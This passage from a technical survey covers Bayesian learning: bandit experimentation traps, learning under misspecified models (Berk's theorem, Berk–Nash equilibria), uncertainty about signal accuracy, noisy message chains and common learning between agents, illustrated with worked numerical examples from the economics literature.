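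The other approach is to assume that signal frequencies differ so much between the two parameter values that patterns in the sequence don't matter. Suppose signal a has a probability of 0.80 to 0.85 in every hidden state under A, and 0.15 to 0.20 in every hidden state under B. However the hidden state moves, the long-run share of a's is at least 0.80 under A and at most 0.20 under B. Cripps and colleagues prove that an observer learns whenever the gap between the two groups of distributions is large enough relative to the variation within each group. The result holds even if the process can't return to some of its states, but the condition is demanding, and the coin that repeats its last outcome fails it completely.

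### Signals the learner chooses

In many settings, people learn about something only by trying it. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the chosen option's payoff. Each choice depends only on past signals, so it adds no information about θ, and the learner can apply Bayes' rule as before. The posterior is still a bounded martingale, so it converges. But the learner may stop collecting signals before the posterior gets close to the truth.

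Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and otherwise pays 0. The learner initially thinks the risky option is equally likely to be good or bad, and cares only about the current period's payoff. The learner begins with the risky option and keeps it when indifferent.

Each success multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the risky option is good, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The learner therefore keeps the risky option as long as failures don't outnumber successes. Once failures outnumber successes by one, the posterior probability of "good" is 0.4, and the expected payoff of the risky option is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The learner then switches to the safe option, sees no more signals about θ, and never switches back.

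Let r be the probability that failures ever lead by one when the risky option is good. The first try fails with probability 0.4. If it succeeds, failures must then gain two on successes, which has probability r². So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², whose solutions are 2/3 and 1. The correct solution is 2/3, because successes outnumber failures in the long run, which leaves a positive chance that failures never lead. The learner therefore abandons a good option for ever with probability 2/3, and with probability 0.4 does so after the first try.

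A bad option always fails often enough for the learner to abandon it. The learner then makes the right choice but is only 60% sure that the option is bad. Overall, the posterior on "good" converges to 1 with probability 1/6 and to 0.4 with probability 5/6. The average is 0.5, the same as the prior, as the martingale property requires.

#### How far patience helps

A learner who cares about the future has a reason to keep trying the risky option, because discovering that it is good improves every later choice. Suppose the learner values each period's payoff at δ times the previous period's. The best policy is to quit once failures outnumber successes by k, where k depends on δ. A learner who follows this policy abandons a good option with probability (2/3)^k. The table shows the best k for several values of δ.

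| Discount factor δ | Lead of failures at which the learner quits | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 11 | 0.01 |

The chance of error falls towards zero as δ approaches 1, but it is positive for every δ below 1. Even a very patient learner will eventually expect to lose more from another try than the information is worth.

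Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) applies this idea to a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. A shop that follows the best policy may still settle permanently on the less profitable price, so two identical shops that both follow it can end up charging different prices.

David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer treated the problem more generally in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988). They showed that a learner's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. In the limit, the learner's best action provides no information that would change those beliefs.

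A learner can get stuck in this way while still receiving signals. Suppose a customer buys at price p with probability 0.8 − 0.4p under A and 1.2 − p under B. The best price is 1 under A and 0.6 under B. A short-sighted seller who gives A probability 1/3 will charge 2/3, which maximises expected revenue. But at that price the customer buys with probability 8/15 under both A and B, so the seller's belief never changes.

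Patience helps this seller more than it helps the bandit learner. Moving the price away from 2/3 by a small amount ε lowers expected revenue by about 0.8ε² and provides information that is also proportional to ε², so the seller will experiment if the future matters enough. The bandit learner cannot make such small experiments. In a related result, Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and co-authors show in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (1991) that whether the learner eventually obtains the highest possible payoff depends heavily on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness.

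#### Forced experiments and free signals

A rule that forces the learner to keep experimenting restores learning. Suppose the learner in the bandit example must try the risky option in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever happened before. The learner then tries it infinitely often, so the posterior on the true value tends to 1. After 10,000 periods, the learner has made at least 100 tries, enough to identify the better option about 98% of the time. If the option is bad, those 100 tries reduce the learner's total payoff by 10, or 0.001 per period, and the average loss tends to zero. But a learner who discounts the future would rather break the rule once the risky option looks bad enough.

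Free signals also solve the problem, because the learner can't choose to stop them. A farmer who has given up on a new crop might still see how it does in a neighbour's field. The free signals can be much less accurate than the learner's own tries, but they mustn't fade too fast. By Kakutani's theorem, an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/(4√t) would be enough, but 1/2 + 1/(4t) would not.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, give a more general condition for a controller that learns how a system behaves while steering it. A situation consists of the system's current state and the controller's action, and a blind zone is a set of parameter values that the signals can't separate in a given situation. With countably many parameter values, they show that the posterior converges to the truth if the true value has positive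 prior probability and the system keeps coming close to a collection of situations that together leave no blind zone. In the bandit example, the safe option's blind zone contains both values, so the learner must keep returning to the risky option.

Their definition of a blind zone is broader than it needs to be. It covers any group of values whose signal distributions are linearly dependent. Coins with biases of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are one example, because the middle distribution is the average of the other two. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these coins, although anyone who tosses one of them often enough will learn which it is.

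#### Learning traps

Learners who never stop collecting signals may still collect the wrong kind. In *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (2020), Annie Liang and Xiaosheng Mu study a community whose members take turns learning about θ. Each member chooses one source, observes a signal from it, makes a prediction about θ and passes all the signals so far on to the next member. Since each member cares only about their own prediction, the community behaves like one short-sighted observer with a perfect memory.

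For example, suppose the members want to know the level of a pollutant, θ, and have three sources, all with independent normal errors:

- A crude test measures θ with an error variance of 1.
- A precise instrument measures θ + b, where b is the instrument's unknown bias, with an error variance of 0.01.
- A calibration check measures b alone, also with an error variance of 0.01.

The prior on b is independent of θ and has a variance of 4. The bias raises the instrument's total error variance to 4.01 for the first member, so the crude test is better. The calibration check is useless on its own because it gives no information about θ. The first member therefore uses the crude test. That test gives no information about b, so every later member faces the same comparison and also uses the crude test.

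Unlike the bandit learner, the community learns θ, but much more slowly than it could. After 100 crude tests, the standard deviation of its beliefs about θ is about 0.1. If it had split the 100 signals evenly between the instrument and the calibration check, the standard deviation would have been about 0.02. To reach that precision with the crude test, the community would need 25 times as many signals.

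Liang and Mu show that such traps depend on how the sources complement one another. The community eventually collects information efficiently if every set of sources that reveals θ also reveals every other unknown quantity, because its members then learn enough to compare the sources correctly. In the example, the crude test reveals θ without revealing b, which makes a trap possible. A single free calibration check would end the trap by reducing the variance of b from 4 to about 0.01. The next member would then choose the instrument, whose total error variance would be about 0.02.

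## Learners with a wrong or uncertain account of their signals

The community that relied on the crude test learned slowly, but its members knew how accurate each source was. Observers often don't know this. A doctor may overrate a test, or a reader may not know how often a newspaper is wrong. A learner who is wrong about the signals can become certain of a false value, and one who is unsure of their accuracy may never become certain of any value.

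### Berk's theorem

Suppose the signals are i.i.d. with true distribution P⁰. If P⁰ differs from P^θ for every θ, the learner's model is misspecified. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the values of θ whose signal distributions are closest to P⁰, meaning those that minimise D(P⁰, θ), the KL divergence of P⁰ from P^θ. Berk calls the set of these values the "asymptotic carrier".

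With finitely many values, the proof is almost the same as for a correct model. Each signal changes the log odds on θ against θ′ by an average of

Σ P⁰(x) log [P^θ(x) / P^θ′(x)] = D(P⁰, θ′) − D(P⁰, θ).

If θ is closer to the truth than θ′, meaning that its signal distribution has a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, the expected log likelihood ratio of θ to θ′ is positive. By the strong law of large numbers, the odds on θ against θ′ then grow exponentially. When the model is correct, the true value has a divergence of zero, so the learner's beliefs converge to it. The argument requires at least one value with a finite divergence. If a signal appears that is impossible under every value, Bayes' rule gives no posterior.

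Suppose A is true and signal a appears 65% of the time, but the learner thinks that a has probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B. Each a multiplies the odds on A by 1.8, and each b divides them by 5. The average change in the log odds on A is

0.65 × log 1.8 − 0.35 × log 5 = −0.18.

The divergence is 0.227 for A and 0.046 for B. If the learner starts with even odds, 100 typical signals move the odds to about 74 million to 1 in favour of B. The learner sees far more b's than A should produce, and B is the only explanation available to the learner.

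KL divergence can rank the values differently from ordinary distance. If 72% of the signals were a's, this would be closer to 90% than to 50%, but the learner would still become certain of B. The learner settles on A only if a's make up more than about 73% of the signals, because b's are so improbable under A that each one counts heavily against it.

Before the first signal, this learner is sure of eventually learning the truth. The martingale theorem guarantees that the posterior converges almost surely under P, the learner's own measure. But Esponda and Pouzo (2014) point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that this guarantee need not hold under the true distribution when the model is wrong. Here P gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of 65%.

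#### Wrong models that lead to the truth

A learner with a wrong model can also reach the right answer. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (2019), Liu, Yan and colleagues consider learners who misjudge a signal that appears 80% of the time when A is true. The table compares three of their wrong models with a correct one, for a learner with even prior odds.

| Supposed probability of a under A | Supposed probability of a under B | Average change in log odds on A | Odds on A after 16 a's in 20 signals |
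|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.83 | 17 million to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 130 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.32 | 280 billion to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.24 | 1 to 130 |

The learner who underrates the signal and the one who overrates it both learn that A is true. At every date, they favour the same value as the learner with the correct model, because all three follow whichever letter has appeared more often. Only their degree of confidence is wrong. The learner who has the signal backwards becomes certain that B is true.

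A learner with a wrong model can also converge to the truth when the parameter is continuous. Suppose each signal is θ plus noise with mean zero and variance 4, but the learner thinks the noise is normal with variance 1. Whatever the shape of the noise, the true θ minimizes the KL divergence, so the posterior converges to it. However, the learner is overconfident at every date. After 100 signals, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.1, while the typical error of the estimate is 0.2, so the learner's 95% intervals contain θ only about 67% of the time. If the learner instead assumes Cauchy noise, the posterior may not converge at all, as in Diaconis and Freedman's location problem.

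Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior settles on one value even if the model is wrong. Exponential-family models, including the normal model here, meet these conditions under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend this result to unknown densities and other infinite-dimensional parameters. As with correct models, the rate of convergence depends on how much prior probability lies near the limit and on the model's entropy.

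#### When two values tie

If two values give the same distribution of signals, the learner's odds between them never change. Two values can also give different distributions but be equally far from the truth. Liu and colleagues describe both cases as observational equivalence, but the learner's beliefs behave very differently in the two cases.

Suppose the learner thinks signal a has probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, but it appears half the time. The lead of a over b is then a random walk with no drift. It swings ever further to both sides of zero, so the posterior never converges. After 10,000 signals, there is a 98% chance that the learner is at least 96% sure of one of the values, which is equally likely to be A or B. The learner will change their mind infinitely often, but at ever longer intervals. By the arcsine law for random walks, there is about a 41% chance that the learner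 has favoured the same value at least 90% of the time, however long the history.

Berk's 1966 paper also contains an example in which the posterior has no limit, which cannot happen with a correct model.

### When actions affect the signals

If the learner's actions influence the signals, the closest value may depend on those actions. Esponda and Pouzo discuss an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean, and thinks the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback plus noise.

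An instructor who praises above-average performances and criticises the rest will find that students do 0.8 worse on average after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. This gives the instructor a reason to criticise some good performances too, which changes both averages. Suppose that insincere feedback lowers the instructor's utility by twice the performance's distance from the average. The instructor then settles on criticising everything below 0.88, or 81% of performances, and believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 while praise lowers it by 1.43.

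This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a single learner, it consists of a way of acting and a belief that meet two conditions:

- the actions are best for the learner, given the belief, and
- the belief gives positive probability only to values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over actions according to how often the learner takes them.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes and the model meets some regularity conditions. Their main theorem is that behaviour can only settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The theorem applies to learners who care only about the current period and whose payoffs are subject to small random shocks. Even when the model is correct, the equilibrium may involve false beliefs about actions the learner never takes, like those of the bandit learner who abandons a good option.

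A learner with a wrong model may still act correctly. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a progressive tax but thinks the tax is a fixed share of income. The worker mistakes the average tax rate for the higher rate on an extra dollar, and so works too much. A worker who thinks the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed share of income is also wrong about the schedule, but correctly estimates the average rate on an extra dollar at the income they choose, and so works the right amount.

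#### Beliefs that cycle

Behaviour doesn't always settle down. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a monopolist who can charge a price x of either 2 or 10. The monopolist sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, with standard normal noise, but considers only two possible demand curves, 40 − 3x (value A) and 37 − 3.5x (value B).

| Price | Actual average sales | Sales expected under A | Sales expected under B |
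|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

A monopolist who is sure of A charges 10, expecting revenue of 100 at that price and 68 at a price of 2. Sales are lower than expected, which shifts the log odds towards B by 32 per period on average. A monopolist who is sure of B charges 2, expecting revenue of 60 at that price and 20 at a price of 10. Sales are then higher than expected, which shifts the log odds back towards A by 8 per period on average. It therefore takes about four periods at the low price to offset each period at the high price. The monopolist keeps moving between near-certainty of A and near-certainty of B forever, and charges the low price 80% of the time.

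There is a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the monopolist charges the low price with probability 0.8 and assigns A a probability of 5/9. The monopolist does charge the low price 80% of the time, but its beliefs never settle at 5/9.

In Esponda and Pouzo's own version, the intercept can be anything from 33 to 40 and the slope anything from 3 to 3.5. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the low price with probability 35/36 and expects sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. They credit the economist Yaw Nyarko with showing in 1991 that, in a special case, no single price can be a steady state.

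#### Which beliefs are stable?

To test whether a learner can settle on a value θ, suppose the learner is already almost sure of it. If the resulting actions generate signals that fit θ better than any other value, the learner tends to become more certain of θ. If another value fits the signals better, the learner moves away from θ. Both demand curves fail this test, which is why the monopolist's beliefs cycle. If several values pass, chance variation in the early signals can determine which one the learner settles on.

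Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii developed a general version of this test in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023). With a wrong model, the odds against a value may not be a martingale or even tend to fall on average, although they typically fall. Their solution is to raise the odds to a small power q. The method works if

Σ P⁰(x) [P^θ′(x) / P^θ(x)]^q < 1

for every other value θ′, where P⁰ is now the distribution of signals under the learner's actions. When θ is strictly closer to P⁰ than θ′ is, this holds for any small enough positive q.

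In Liu and colleagues' example, A is true, and the learner who overrates the signal multiplies the odds against A by 1/9 after each a and by 9 after each b. The average factor is 0.8/9 + 0.2 × 9 = 1.89, so the expected odds against A nearly double with every signal. But the square root of the odds is multiplied on average by 0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.87. It is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, a sequence whose expected next value is at most its present one, and it converges to zero. This also means that if the odds against A are 1 to 100, the chance that they ever return to even is at most √(1/100), or 10%.

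Liu and colleagues use only the condition with q = 1, which this learner fails, so they claim convergence in probability for such learners and almost-sure convergence only for more cautious ones. For someone learning alone, the strong law of large numbers makes convergence almost sure in both cases. The distinction matters in the networks they study, where people average their beliefs with their neighbours'.

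When actions depend on beliefs, the inequality needs to hold only for the actions the learner takes when nearly certain of θ. The same bound then shows that a learner who gets close enough to certainty will probably stay there.

*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) shows how a fixed false belief about one quantity can distort learning about another. A student's results depend on ability and on the effect of effort. The school never revises its false belief about the student's average ability, but it updates its belief about how productive the student's effort is. If it underrates ability, it credits good results to productive effort. It then assesses the student more closely, which makes the student work harder and reduces the school's error about productivity. If it overrates ability, it concludes that effort is unproductive and assesses the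 student less closely, so the student works less and the school becomes more pessimistic.

For a numerical version, let h be the intensity of assessment and β the productivity of effort, and suppose that effort adds hβ² to the student's results. The true β is 1, the school overrates ability by 0.2, and it sets h to 0.8 times its estimate of β. In a steady state, the estimate β̂ must make the school's expected result equal the actual one:

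0.2 + 0.8β̂ × β̂² = 0.8β̂ × 1.

The solutions are about 0.84 and 0.27. An estimate above 0.27 moves towards 0.84, while one below 0.27 falls to the lowest value the school considers possible. If the school overrated ability by more than about 0.31, there would be no solution, and its estimate would always fall to that lowest value. In Echenique and Li's learning model, beliefs almost surely converge to a stable steady state.

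### Uncertainty about accuracy

A more careful learner might admit not knowing how accurate the signals are. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study a learner who thinks any accuracy is possible.

Let f_A be the learner's prior density for the probability of signal a if θ is A, and f_B the density if θ is B. Both are continuous and positive everywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of a particular history with k a's in t signals under A is

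∫ r^k (1 − r)^(t−k) f_A(r) dr.

As t grows, the term r^k (1 − r)^(t−k) becomes a narrow peak around k/t. If the share of a's tends to ρ, the integral is therefore close to f_A(ρ) times the area under the peak. The same area appears under B and cancels, so

P(A | h_t) / P(B | h_t) → (p(A) / p(B)) × (f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)).

The learner discovers ρ exactly, but ρ is possible under both values of θ, so θ is not identifiable. The learner's belief converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 that depends on the prior over θ and on the densities.

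For example, suppose a signal matches θ with the same unknown probability under both values. The learner begins with a uniform prior on this accuracy and tests the source on ten cases with known answers, of which it gets seven right. On a new question, 70% of the source's signals are a. Either A is true and the accuracy is 0.7, or B is true and the accuracy is 0.3. Further signals can't distinguish these possibilities, but the ten test cases favour an accuracy of 0.7 over 0.3 by (7/3)^4, or 29.6 to 1. With even prior odds on θ, the posterior on A therefore tends to 0.97.

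| Signals, 70% of them a | Posterior on A, accuracy known to be 0.7 | Posterior on A, accuracy learned from ten test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.827 |
| 100 | above 0.999999 | 0.953 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999999 | 0.966 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.967 |

Infinitely many signals from a source with ten test cases are exactly as informative as ten signals from a source of known accuracy. Without any test cases, the posterior would stay at one half.

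A sceptic who starts with a prior of 0.01 on A and sees the same test cases and signals ends up with a belief of 0.23 in A. The two learners disagree about θ forever, although both come to expect 70% of future signals to be a.

Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme to show how a signal could plausibly point the wrong way. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that something is wrong with the measurements.

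#### Why a little uncertainty can matter

With 100 test cases, 70 of them correct, the limiting odds on A would be (7/3)^40 to 1. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result that as the learner's uncertainty about the signal frequencies shrinks to zero, the learner becomes almost sure of learning θ, provided the expected frequencies differ between the values of θ.

Agreement between two learners is more fragile. Suppose one is 99% sure that the accuracy is within 0.005 of 0.70, and the other is 99% sure that it is within 0.005 of 0.72. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all accuracies. Their priors on A are 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. If 70% of the signals are a, the first learner becomes almost certain of A. The second did not expect this frequency, so they decide that the signals are uninformative and return to their prior of 2/3. If 72% are a, the second learner becomes almost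 certain of A and the first returns to 1/3. Each is about 99% sure in advance that they will learn θ and that the other won't.

A buyer can delay trade if she expects to learn θ while the seller's belief stays the same. Suppose an asset pays 1 if θ is A and nothing if θ is B. The buyer's prior on A is 2/3, the seller's is 1/3, and the buyer sets the price. Buying immediately at 1/3 gives the buyer an expected gain of 1/3. Waiting to learn θ, and buying at 1/3 only if θ is A, gives her an expected gain of about 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If both expected to agree eventually, she would buy at once.

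Acemoglu and colleagues show that every standard model has some arbitrarily small change that leads to lasting disagreement of this kind. But the change has to take a particular form, and they identify conditions under which agreement survives, one of which concerns the tails of the learners' densities over the signals' accuracy. Suppose one learner expects an accuracy of 0.75 and the other 0.70, and the signals match θ 75% of the time. To favour the false value, the second learner would have to believe that the accuracy is 0.25, which is 0.45 from their expectation, whereas the true accuracy of 0.75 is only 0.05 away. If their density is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the odds on the true value are about 22,000 to 1, and they grow without limit as the standard deviation shrinks.

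If the tails instead fall like a power of the distance, shrinking the uncertainty doesn't help, because the ratio of the two densities stays the same. With a power of 2, the odds on the truth remain at (0.45/0.05)² = 81 to 1. The learners then disagree forever, but only by about 0.01. For expected accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the lasting disagreement would be 0.26. Fat tails therefore cause serious disagreement only when the learners start with quite different expectations. (One list in the paper states the results for thin and fat tails the wrong way round, but the derivation is correct.)

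Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the uncertainty is small enough, the two learners' beliefs stay close for any chosen number of signals before agreement breaks down. In their numerical example, however, the learners know the accuracy to about three decimal places, yet expected disagreement starts to grow rapidly after only about 30 signals.

A single learner who doesn't know the signals' accuracy still learns θ if she knows that the possible frequencies under A and B don't overlap. For example, it is enough to be sure that the accuracy is above one half. But two such learners may disagree. Suppose both are sure that a has a probability of at least 0.75 under A. Under B, the first thinks that b has a probability of at least 0.75, and the second thinks it is at least 0.99. If 24.5% of the signals are a, the first learner becomes certain of B. By Berk's theorem, the second becomes certain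 of A, because for her that frequency fits B even worse than it fits A.

### Messages that pass through many people

People often receive information that has passed through several others. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study a learner who hears from many independent sources, each at the end of a chain of T steps. The truth is 0 or 1. At every step, a 0 becomes a 1 with probability μ₀₁, and a 1 becomes a 0 with probability μ₁₀. Let M = 1 − μ₀₁ − μ₁₀ and ρ = μ₀₁/(μ₀₁ + μ₁₀). When no messages are lost, the share of 1s among a very large number of messages is

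ρ + (1 − ρ)M^T if the truth is 1, and ρ − ρM^T if it is 0.

The two shares differ by M^T after T steps. If both error rates are 0.1, the shares are 55.4% and 44.6% after ten steps, and 50.6% and 49.4% after 20. A learner who knows the error rates can still learn the truth, but the number of sources needed grows in proportion to 1/M^(2T), which is on the order of 90 at ten steps and 7,500 at 20.

If the learner is unsure of the error rates, even infinitely many sources may not be enough to learn the truth. Suppose the learner knows that the rates add up to 0.2 and that ρ is between 0.45 and 0.55, with a uniform prior over that range. At ten steps, the share of 1s is between 50.9% and 59.8% if the truth is 1, and between 40.2% and 49.1% if it is 0. These ranges don't overlap, so the learner learns the truth. At 20 steps, the ranges are 45.6% to 55.5% if the truth is 1 and 44.5% to 54.4% if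 it is 0. With probability 88%, the share falls where they overlap, and the learner's belief about the truth stays at its prior.

Jackson and colleagues prove that as the chains grow longer, the posterior tends to the prior, however many sources there are. The theorem requires only that ρ have a continuous, positive density on an interval, which can be very narrow. Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives the same result when f_A and f_B become almost identical. In their paper, a learner with little uncertainty expects to learn almost everything, but here the same small uncertainty eventually prevents all learning because the difference between f_A and f_B shrinks while the uncertainty doesn't.

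The result also holds when people are more likely to pass on one kind of message than the other. It doesn't apply to short chains if the uncertainty is small enough. Jackson and colleagues add that sources at different known distances would help the learner. With enough sources at two distances, the learner could ignore the error rates, because the share of 1s falls with distance if the truth is 1 and rises if the truth is 0.

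### Noticing that the model doesn't fit

The learner in Berk's theorem does not detect that their account of the signals is wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares A with B. A learner who expects 90% of signals to be a under A and 50% under B, and sees 650 in 1,000, has seen a result with a probability below 1 in 10^19 under B and even lower under A. The learner still treats any surprising frequency as sampling error, however large the sample. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this an unappealing feature of the standard model.

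A learner could guard against this by giving a small prior probability to a wider model. Suppose the learner gives 1% to a model in which signal a can have any probability, with a uniform prior over that probability under each of A and B. When 65% of the signals are a, the wider model becomes more probable than the original after about 135 signals, and the learner soon forecasts the signals correctly. But under the wider model, the signals are equally likely whether A or B is true, so the learner's probability for A, which falls to about 0.01 after 40 signals, rises to 0.09 after 100 and almost 0.5 after 300.

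Widening the model therefore keeps the learner from becoming certain of a false value, but the learner still cannot identify the true one. To learn θ, the learner needs another kind of evidence about how the signals work, such as test cases with known answers or messages from different distances. Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude that public policy would have to reduce the noise in communication or teach people how much noise there is.

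Some wrong models also fit the signals perfectly. If the learner thinks that a has probability 0.65 under B, and A is true but produces a's at that rate, no test on the signals will reveal the error. The same is true of the school that overrates ability by 0.2 and settles on a productivity of 0.84, because the average result it expects equals the actual average. The error would show up only if the school changed something, such as its assessment intensity, which is 0.67 in the steady state. If it assessed some students at 0.9, their average result would be about 0.07 higher than it expected. Since individual results have a standard deviation of about 1, the school would need roughly 900 such students for the gap to reach two standard errors.

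## From individual learning to common learning among several people

An observer with the right model and enough informative signals becomes as confident about the parameter as any decision requires. This suffices for someone who acts alone, but when two people can succeed only together, each must also be confident that the other is confident.

### A project that needs two people

In their 2006 draft, Cripps and colleagues describe two people who can each choose action A, choose action B or wait. If both choose the action that matches θ, each gains 1. Anyone who acts in any other case loses c, and anyone who waits gets nothing. Ann should therefore choose A only if

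P(θ is A and Bob chooses A | her history) ≥ c/(c + 1).

With a loss of 9, Ann has to be 90% sure before she chooses A. Suppose she and Bob each plan to choose A once their own posterior on A reaches 0.9. Ann would then do better to wait until she is also 90% sure that Bob's posterior has reached 0.9. If Bob reasons the same way, she should wait until she is 90% sure that he is 90% sure that her posterior has reached 0.9, and so on.

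Suppose their signals have accuracy 0.7 and are independent of each other given θ, and they must decide after a fixed number of signals. The table shows how often they act when θ is A, in the equilibrium where they act most often.

| Signals each | Chance that Ann is at least 90% sure of A | Chance that both choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.99 |

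After 20 signals, Ann would wait even if she knew that θ was A, because the chance that Bob is confident enough to act is only 0.89. Bob waits for the same reason. After 30 signals, the chance that the other is confident enough is 0.96. If Ann has the smallest lead that makes her at least 90% sure, her posterior is 0.967, and she puts the probability of success at 0.967 × 0.96 = 0.93, so she acts.

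### Common q-belief and common learning

A person q-believes an event if they give it probability at least q. The event is common q-belief if everyone q-believes it, everyone q-believes that everyone q-believes it, and so on. Write B(E) for the event that everyone q-believes E at date t. Then E is common q-belief on the event

C(E) = B(E) ∩ B(B(E)) ∩ B(B(B(E))) ∩ …

Common knowledge corresponds to q = 1. In the running example nobody ever becomes certain of θ, so Ann and Bob can at best reach common q-belief with q close to 1. They commonly learn θ if, for every q below 1, the P^θ-probability that θ is common q-belief tends to 1. Common learning implies individual learning, because θ is common q-belief only if each person q-believes it.

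In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet found a way to establish common q-belief without checking its infinitely many conditions one by one. An event is q-evident if everyone q-believes it whenever it occurs. θ is common q-belief exactly when some q-evident event has occurred on which everyone q-believes θ. To prove common learning, it is enough to find such an event for each date and show that its probability tends to 1.

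In the joint project, whenever both people choose A in equilibrium, each knows their own choice and gives probability at least c/(c + 1) to θ being A and the other choosing A. The event that both choose A is therefore q-evident for q = c/(c + 1), so it must be common q-belief that θ is A when they act. Conversely, for any loss c, common learning guarantees an equilibrium in which they eventually act with probability close to 1.

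### Public signals and independent signals

If all signals are public, everyone has the same posterior and knows it, so individual learning immediately gives common learning. In the joint project, after ten public signals, Ann and Bob would both choose A 65% of the time, instead of never.

Independent private signals also work, for almost the opposite reason. Cripps and colleagues consider the event F that both people give θ a probability of at least √q, and it passes all three tests:

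- Individual learning means that, when θ is true, each person eventually reaches √q with probability above √q. Since their signals are independent, both do so with probability above √q × √q = q.
- On F, both q-believe θ, because √q is greater than q.
- On F, Ann gives θ a probability of at least √q. Given θ, her signals contain no information about Bob's, so she gives a probability above √q to his having reached √q. Multiplying the two, she gives F a probability above q.

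Ann's signals can mislead her about Bob only by misleading her about θ. The proof allows any number of signals and any dependence over time among each person's signals. Liang notes that it extends to n people if the nth root of q replaces the square root.

### Correlated signals

When signals are correlated across people, an unusual run of her own signals can mislead Ann about Bob's signals even when she is right about θ. Cripps and colleagues proved in 2008 that individual learning still implies common learning if there are finitely many parameter values and possible signals, and signals are independent and identically distributed over time. The signals within a period can be correlated across people in any way.

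An example from Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2022), in *Learning Efficiency of Multi-Agent Information Structures*, helps to explain why. Each person's signal has accuracy 0.7. With probability 1/2 the two people receive the same signal in a given period, and otherwise they receive independent ones. When θ is A, Bob sees an a with probability 0.85 if Ann sees an a, and with probability 0.35 if she sees a b. If a's make up a share f of Ann's signals, she therefore expects Bob's share, given A, to be

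0.85f + 0.35(1 − f) = 0.35 + 0.5f.

If her own share is 0.7, the expected share under A, she also expects 0.7 for Bob. If hers is only 0.6, she expects 0.65 for him, half as far from 0.7, because she attributes part of her shortfall to chance that affected only her own signals.

This contraction gives the q-evident event F, the event that both shares lie between 0.6 and 0.8. When A is true, the probability of F tends to 1 by the law of large numbers, and on F both people are eventually almost sure of A. Even if Ann's share is 0.6, at the edge of the range, she expects Bob's to be well inside it. Given A, she puts the chance that his share is in the range at about 91% after 100 signals and above 99.99% after 1,000. Without the contraction, she might expect Bob's share to be at the edge too, and give only about even odds that it is inside.

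For the general case, Cripps and colleagues apply the step twice. If Ann's share is 0.6, she expects Bob to expect her share to be 0.675. The rule that turns her frequencies into what she expects Bob to expect is the transition rule of a Markov chain, and the distribution of her signals under θ is a stationary distribution of that chain. With finitely many signals, applying the rule enough times brings all frequencies closer together by at least a fixed factor. If some of Ann's signals reveal for certain which group Bob's signal belongs to, both people know how often each group has occurred, and the argument applies within each group.

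#### How fast people learn in common

Frick and colleagues show that, in the long run, common learning is as fast as the slowest person's individual learning, even though it involves infinitely many layers of belief. If Ann's signals have accuracy 0.7 and Bob's 0.6, the chance that θ is not yet common q-belief falls at Bob's Chernoff rate of 0.020 per signal, not at Ann's rate of 0.087. Giving Ann better signals would not raise the rate, and neither would telling either of them more about the other's signals, unless they also learned something about θ from it.

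Correlation does not affect this long-run rate, but it can matter a great deal in the short run. In an example from *Commonality of Information and Commonality of Beliefs* (Awaya and Krishna, 2022), a project is good or bad with equal probability. Investing costs 0.95 and returns 1 if the project is good and the other person also invests. Each person sees two signals. A bad project always gives a 0, while a good one gives each person a 1 with probability 0.8, so a single 1 proves the project is good.

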